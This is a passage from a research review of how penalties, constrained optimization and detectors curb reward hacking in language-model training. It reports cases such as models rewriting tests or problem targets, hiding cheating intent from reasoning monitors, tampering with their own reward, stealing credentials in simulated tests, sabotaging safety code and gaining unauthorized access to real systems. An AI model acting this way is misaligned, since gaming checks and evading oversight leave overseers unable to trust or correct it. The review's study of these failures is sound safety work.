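Safe RLHF, which researchers at Peking University introduced in 2023, applied the idea to safety. It trains a reward model on judgments of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgments of harm. The policy then maximizes reward while a multiplier keeps the average cost below a limit. Because the limit applies only to the average, the method is better suited to a general safety standard than to an exploit that must never occur.

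*Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) builds on this work, using its data and its reward and cost models. It started from a policy trained with a fixed weight of 2, then let the weight adapt. Another 20 training steps, which took less than an hour, improved the results. Raising the maximum weight from 5 to 10 changed neither score, so the maximum did not need careful tuning.

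*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) applies learned multipliers to training that compares rollouts within a group. If the rollouts in a group differ only in whether they violate the constraint, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the multiplier, so raising it changes nothing for that group. Raising it has an effect only in groups where task rewards also differ.

#### The IR3 comparison

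In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested a fixed penalty and an adaptive multiplier on the same exploits, using Llama-2-7B. They first compared the model's responses before and after RLHF to reconstruct the reward that would explain the change. They then split this reward into interpretable features and used a small set of known exploits to find which features contributed an unusually large amount to the exploits' scores.

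The simplest repair removed those features from the reward. The next two also discouraged them, one with a fixed penalty and the other with a multiplier that kept the features' average contribution below a limit. The fourth fine-tuned the model on its own best responses instead of using reinforcement learning.

| Repair | True reward | Gap between proxy and true reward | Harmless requests refused |
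|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| Remove the features | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| Fixed penalty | **4.38** | **0.41** | **8.2%** |
| Adaptive multiplier | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% |
| Fine-tune on best responses | 4.12 | 0.71 | 11.5% |

The fixed penalty and the adaptive multiplier nearly tied. In a separate test on excessive length, the multiplier was slightly ahead, and fine-tuning had the highest win rate. Most of the benefit came from identifying the right features, since removing them closed the gap by 1.24 points and the fixed penalty closed it by only another 0.21. With the multiplier, the designer doesn't have to tune a penalty weight but must instead choose a limit, typically 10–20% of the features' original contribution. Both methods need about 100 to 500 examples of the exploit.

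### Have feasibility-first and Pareto methods been tested?

No experiment in language-model training appears to compare a penalty, a feasibility-first gate and a Pareto method on the same known exploit. The nearest evidence comes from tasks with ordinary constraints.

*Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) trained a language model to write programs that solve constrained optimization problems, with a simulator to check the solutions. Its main method used a hard feasibility gate. The researchers also tried replacing the gate with a penalty that grew with the violations, leaving the rest of the setup unchanged. Over three runs, the average pass rate with the graded penalty was 57.4%, lower than with the gate, and most failures were still constraint violations. This result conflicts with Richardson and colleagues' guideline that penalties should reflect the distance from feasibility. It comes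 from one task with an exact checker, so it may not hold for a detector that makes mistakes.

*TEMPO* (2026) uses a stricter gate for backtesting, in which a model makes predictions about past events and must not use later information. The policy earns a reward for performance only if no rollout in the group breaks the rule. If each of $G$ rollouts breaks it independently with probability $q$, the whole group passes with probability

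$$(1-q)^G .$$

For a group of 16, this is 85% when $q$ is 1% and 19% when $q$ is 10%, so the policy loses much of its reward even at a low violation rate. The paper argues that any finite penalty weight would let a policy trade violations for performance, but this is true only if the possible gain has no limit. In the coding task, no exploit can gain more than 3 points, so with a perfect detector any penalty above 3 makes every exploit worse than an honest failure. The gate also magnifies detector errors. With the medium-threshold probe, only about 20% of entirely honest groups would pass.

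Pareto methods for language models mostly address trade-offs between desirable qualities. In *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, He and Maghsudi (2025) developed an efficient method for balancing several rewards. They report that it outperformed their baselines on models with 125 million to 7 billion parameters. The method converges to a point where no small change improves one reward without reducing another, but a model at that point could still use an exploit. *ParetoHqD* (2025) selects training examples with good trade-offs and reports a wider range of results than weighted sums gave.

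*POCA* (2026) applies Pareto dominance within groups of rollouts, though for a model that generates images containing text. It reinforces the outputs that no other output in the group dominates and discourages those at the opposite extreme. With a yes-or-no exploit detector, this would work well when the group contains a correct solution, since that solution would dominate both the exploits and the honest failures. When the group has no correct solution, an exploit has the higher score and an honest failure has the lower violation, so neither dominates the other. Pareto dominance would therefore not favor honest attempts over exploits on problems the policy can't solve, where exploiting raises the score most.

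## Does penalizing one exploit also suppress exploits not yet found?

A designer can penalize only known exploits, but patching would take far fewer rounds if each penalty also discouraged exploits not yet found. Training might give the policy a *general aversion* to exploiting its score, in which case an incomplete list of penalties would do little harm. Or it might produce only *pattern avoidance*, in which the policy drops the penalized behavior and nothing else. The designer would then have to find every exploit that scores higher than the intended behavior.

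The penalized reward doesn't by itself discourage other exploits. In the four-program example, exploit B still outscores the honest program after a penalty on exploit A. If B becomes rarer anyway, it must be because of how the neural network generalizes, since an update that makes one output less likely also affects similar outputs. This suppression is fragile because training reinforces B whenever it appears in a rollout. The suppression therefore protects the designer only while it keeps B out of nearly all rollouts.

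Training can also teach a model to evade the detector. According to *Countdown-Code*, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that a model that had cheated openly on coding tasks later hid its intentions in its written reasoning while still cheating at a high rate. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what their grader will reward. Such a model could learn what the grader penalizes without becoming any less inclined to cheat in other ways.

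### What an experiment has to hold out

Testing the policy on new problems isn't enough to tell these possibilities apart. The experiment also has to include exploits that no penalty covered.

| Test after training with a penalty | What a low exploit rate would show |
|---|---|
| New problems, same exploit | The policy avoids the penalized pattern |
| New kinds of task, same exploit | The avoidance isn't tied to the training task |
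| New types of exploit | The policy has learned something broader than one pattern |
| New types of exploit, after further training that rewards them | The broader aversion lasts |

The experiment also needs two controls. One is to ask the policy directly for the new exploits, because a policy that can't find them will seem to be avoiding them. The other is a model that never learned to exploit. If the penalized model exploits as often as this model, the penalty may have only kept it from developing a habit of exploiting.

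EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tests whether training on some exploits carries over to others, although it trained models to exploit instead of penalizing them. Its dataset has about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The researchers fine-tuned models on examples of 13 types and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases, but Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. The models therefore differed in their inclination to use the new exploits, not in their ability to find them. If aversion to exploits generalizes in the same way, how broadly a penalty works could depend on the model family.

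No published experiment appears to have run the full test on a penalty. The available results cover parts of it.

### Countdown-Code

In the *Countdown-Code* testbed, a model must combine several numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. One file contains the problem and a blank for the answer, and another contains the test. The model returns edited versions of both files, so it can cheat by changing either the problem or the test. One model was given the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, and it changed the target to 175, which it could reach. Another rewrote the test to accept any answer. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes, while the true reward checks the answer against the original problem.

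Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which about 1.2% (fewer than 200) cheated. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to cheat without those examples, cheated on 96% of problems.

The researchers retrained this model with a flat penalty $p$ of 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75:

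$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the test passes and the answer is correct,}\\ 1-p & \text{if the test passes but the answer is wrong,}\\ 0 & \text{if the test fails.} \end{cases}$$

Even with the heaviest penalty, cheating earned a reward of 0.25, while an honest failure earned nothing. Honest work therefore had a higher expected reward only on problems the model could solve more than 25% of the time. With a penalty of 0.25, that threshold rose to 75%. The penalties still kept the exploit rate below 20%, with larger penalties working better, and the model's honest performance continued to improve.

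Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning worked better than any penalty. The exploit rate stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest in the experiment. But the designer must identify the cheating examples in advance.

#### Transfer to new tasks

The researchers then tested the models on two sets of ordinary programming problems, HumanEval and the harder LeetCodeDataset. The models could see up to three tests per problem, while other tests were hidden. A language model checked each program that passed the visible tests for cheating, such as returning the expected answers without computing them.

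| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Cheating on HumanEval | Cheating on LeetCodeDataset |
|---|---|---|
| After reinforcement learning, no penalty | 38% | 14% |
| After reinforcement learning, with penalties | Down to 15% | Down to 3% |

These tasks are new, and the exploit is only related to the penalized one. In training, the model cheated by rewriting the test, whereas here it wrote the visible answers into its program. The penalty never applied to that behavior, so the decline is some evidence that the penalty affects more than the exact behavior it targets.

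This is weaker evidence of a general aversion to cheating. Before this training, the model cheated on only 3% of its passing HumanEval solutions. Training without a penalty raised the rate by 35 percentage points, and the penalties prevented about two-thirds of that increase, which still left the rate above where it started. The penalized model may have cheated less during training and so had less of a habit to carry over to new tasks.

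The measure may also exaggerate the change, because it counts cheating only among programs that pass the visible tests. If a model's honest passes doubled from 30 to 60 while its cheating passes stayed at 18, the rate would fall from 38% to 23% without any reduction in cheating. All the penalty results come from one model, and the new tasks used almost the same two-file format and instructions as the training task, which could have helped the penalty's effect carry over. The penalty also covered both ways of cheating in the original game, so the experiment did not test whether penalizing one would suppress the other.

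### How far does learned exploitation spread?

If exploiting one reward makes a model more likely to exploit others, preventing the first exploit avoids more harm than that exploit would cause by itself. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, found that exploitation spread in both directions between code and conversation. Training a model to game coding tests raised its rate of *sycophancy*, agreeing with users who are wrong, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%.

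MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) reported more serious effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Claude models that learned to cheat in coding environments went on to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety-related code. Preventing the cheating or making safety training more varied limited this spread to other misbehavior. Inoculation prompting did too, even when the model still learned to cheat.

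Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and got less consistent results. In one version, they fine-tuned four models on synthetic documents about the exploits, then trained them in environments where those exploits worked. Two Olmo models learned to cheat, but two GPT-OSS models didn't. The Olmo models' average rates of misaligned behavior ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. Much of this behavior came from a single test, in which the Olmo models framed a colleague in 15% to 65% of cases. Some models also became more misaligned after fine-tuning on the documents, before any reinforcement learning, so learning to cheat wasn't the only cause.

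Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 80 production environments with known exploits. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the trained model stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. The starting checkpoint never made such attacks. The trained model appeared aligned, however, when there was no clear grader or when no misbehavior would earn a high reward. This suggests that it had learned to pursue reward by many means, including some very different from the exploits in training.

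These experiments support penalizing exploits early, before a habit forms, but they don't show whether a later penalty can undo the habit. Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested a similar question in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained models on tasks that allowed increasingly serious forms of gaming, beginning with political flattery. A small share of the time, the models then rewrote their own reward in a task they hadn't trained on. Retraining them not to game the milder tasks made this untargeted exploit rarer but didn't eliminate it.

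Developers can also try to teach good conduct directly through *character training*, which aims to shape a model's general dispositions. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that character training and inoculation prompting haven't overcome these problems in practice, and attributes the problems mainly to poor incentives on tasks that are hard to check.

### A detector can generalize even if the policy doesn't

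A single penalty can also cover several exploits if its detector recognizes all of them. Beigi and colleagues trained an "auditor", a classifier that uses a reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability that a response is genuine. During training, they multiplied the reward by a power of that probability, so a response that looked like an exploit received almost no reward.

They trained auditors on one kind of exploit and used them in training on the others. Lower numbers are better throughout the table.

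| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Response length | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No auditor | 72.4% | 347 tokens | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | **38.4%** | 178 tokens | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | **162 tokens** | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 tokens | **19.6%** |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 tokens | 21.4% |

An auditor trained on sycophancy worked almost as well against excessive length as one trained on length. It was much less effective against code gaming, which it reduced by 13 percentage points, compared with 42 for a code auditor. For this kind of detector, sycophancy and length seem to belong to one family of exploits and code gaming to another.

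The auditor continued to adjust rewards during training on each new task, so these results don't show that the policy would keep avoiding exploits without the auditor. They suggest a designer may need only one detector for each family of exploits, but the designer still needs an example from each family or a detector that happens to cover it.

### A penalty can make another fault worse

Pattern avoidance is not the worst possible result. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, penalized long responses while training a small Llama model against a reward model:

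$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{old}} - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}, \qquad \lambda \in \{0, 4, 8\}.$$

The length penalty shortened responses as intended, but the model also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty ($\lambda = 0$), confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Each setting used four random seeds.

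Lamparth and colleagues attribute the effect to optimization shifting between correlated features, such as length and confidence, when a penalty blocks one of them. A simpler mechanism may also contribute. Qualifications take up tokens, so a penalty on every token rewards leaving them out. A penalty only on needless padding might not have had this effect.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the fault elsewhere or overcorrects, even if the true quality of every response is known. The difference appears only in the responses of a policy trained on the corrected reward. This fits what Baldo and colleagues found. Their retrained reward model did as well as the old one on its test set, but a policy then exploited it in new ways. Lamparth and colleagues also found that none of 30 published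 works on correcting such faults reported enough evidence to rule out that the fault had moved elsewhere.

### Corrections for well-described failures

Varied examples of a failure may help a correction generalize. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in small open models. For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks from different sources. Most of the methods they chose trained the model on its own outputs instead of adding a penalty to a reward.

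In all ten cases, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen that tested for the same failure. When the agents optimized for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. However, the human researchers had only one attempt, while the agents could revise their methods after seeing the results.

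This is good evidence that a correction can extend to new examples of a failure that has already been described and measured in several ways. It doesn't show that correcting one failure suppresses a different one, and Chen and colleagues warn that it can make another worse. They required an agent working on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 to address all ten failures together, and they rejected any method that significantly worsened one of them.

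They also list unknown failures as an obstacle to automating this work, because without a benchmark the agents have nothing to optimize. They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is when a general aversion would matter most.

### Do newer models exploit less?

Released models offer a less controlled comparison. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview system card (a report on a model's capabilities and safety), compares that model's exploit rates with those of Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. Newer models have since succeeded both.

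| Impossible task | Told not to exploit? | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Yes | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Computer use | No | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Computer use | Yes | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model exploited less in every condition, and the difference was largest when the models were told not to. But the models differ in much more than the corrections Anthropic made between them, so the table can't show what any one correction achieved. The amount of reinforcement learning alone may matter. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related DeepSeek models on identical tasks and found substantially more exploitation in the one trained with reinforcement learning.

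Lower rates on these tests also don't rule out other exploits. The summary lists other faults in Mythos Preview, including fabricating input data and citing sources it hadn't consulted. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain examined a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software bugs. In 63% of its successful solutions, the model had retrieved the existing fix instead of working one out. Impossible coding problems can't reveal this exploit because they have no fix to retrieve. Scores dropped sharply when the testers hid the code's history and restricted internet access, so removing access to existing fixes was at least part of the remedy.

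Some failures were discovered only after release. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real third-party systems. It initially searched roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed the ones containing the fourth incident. In a later system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after such disclosures. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training plausibly contributed to recent incidents of this kind.
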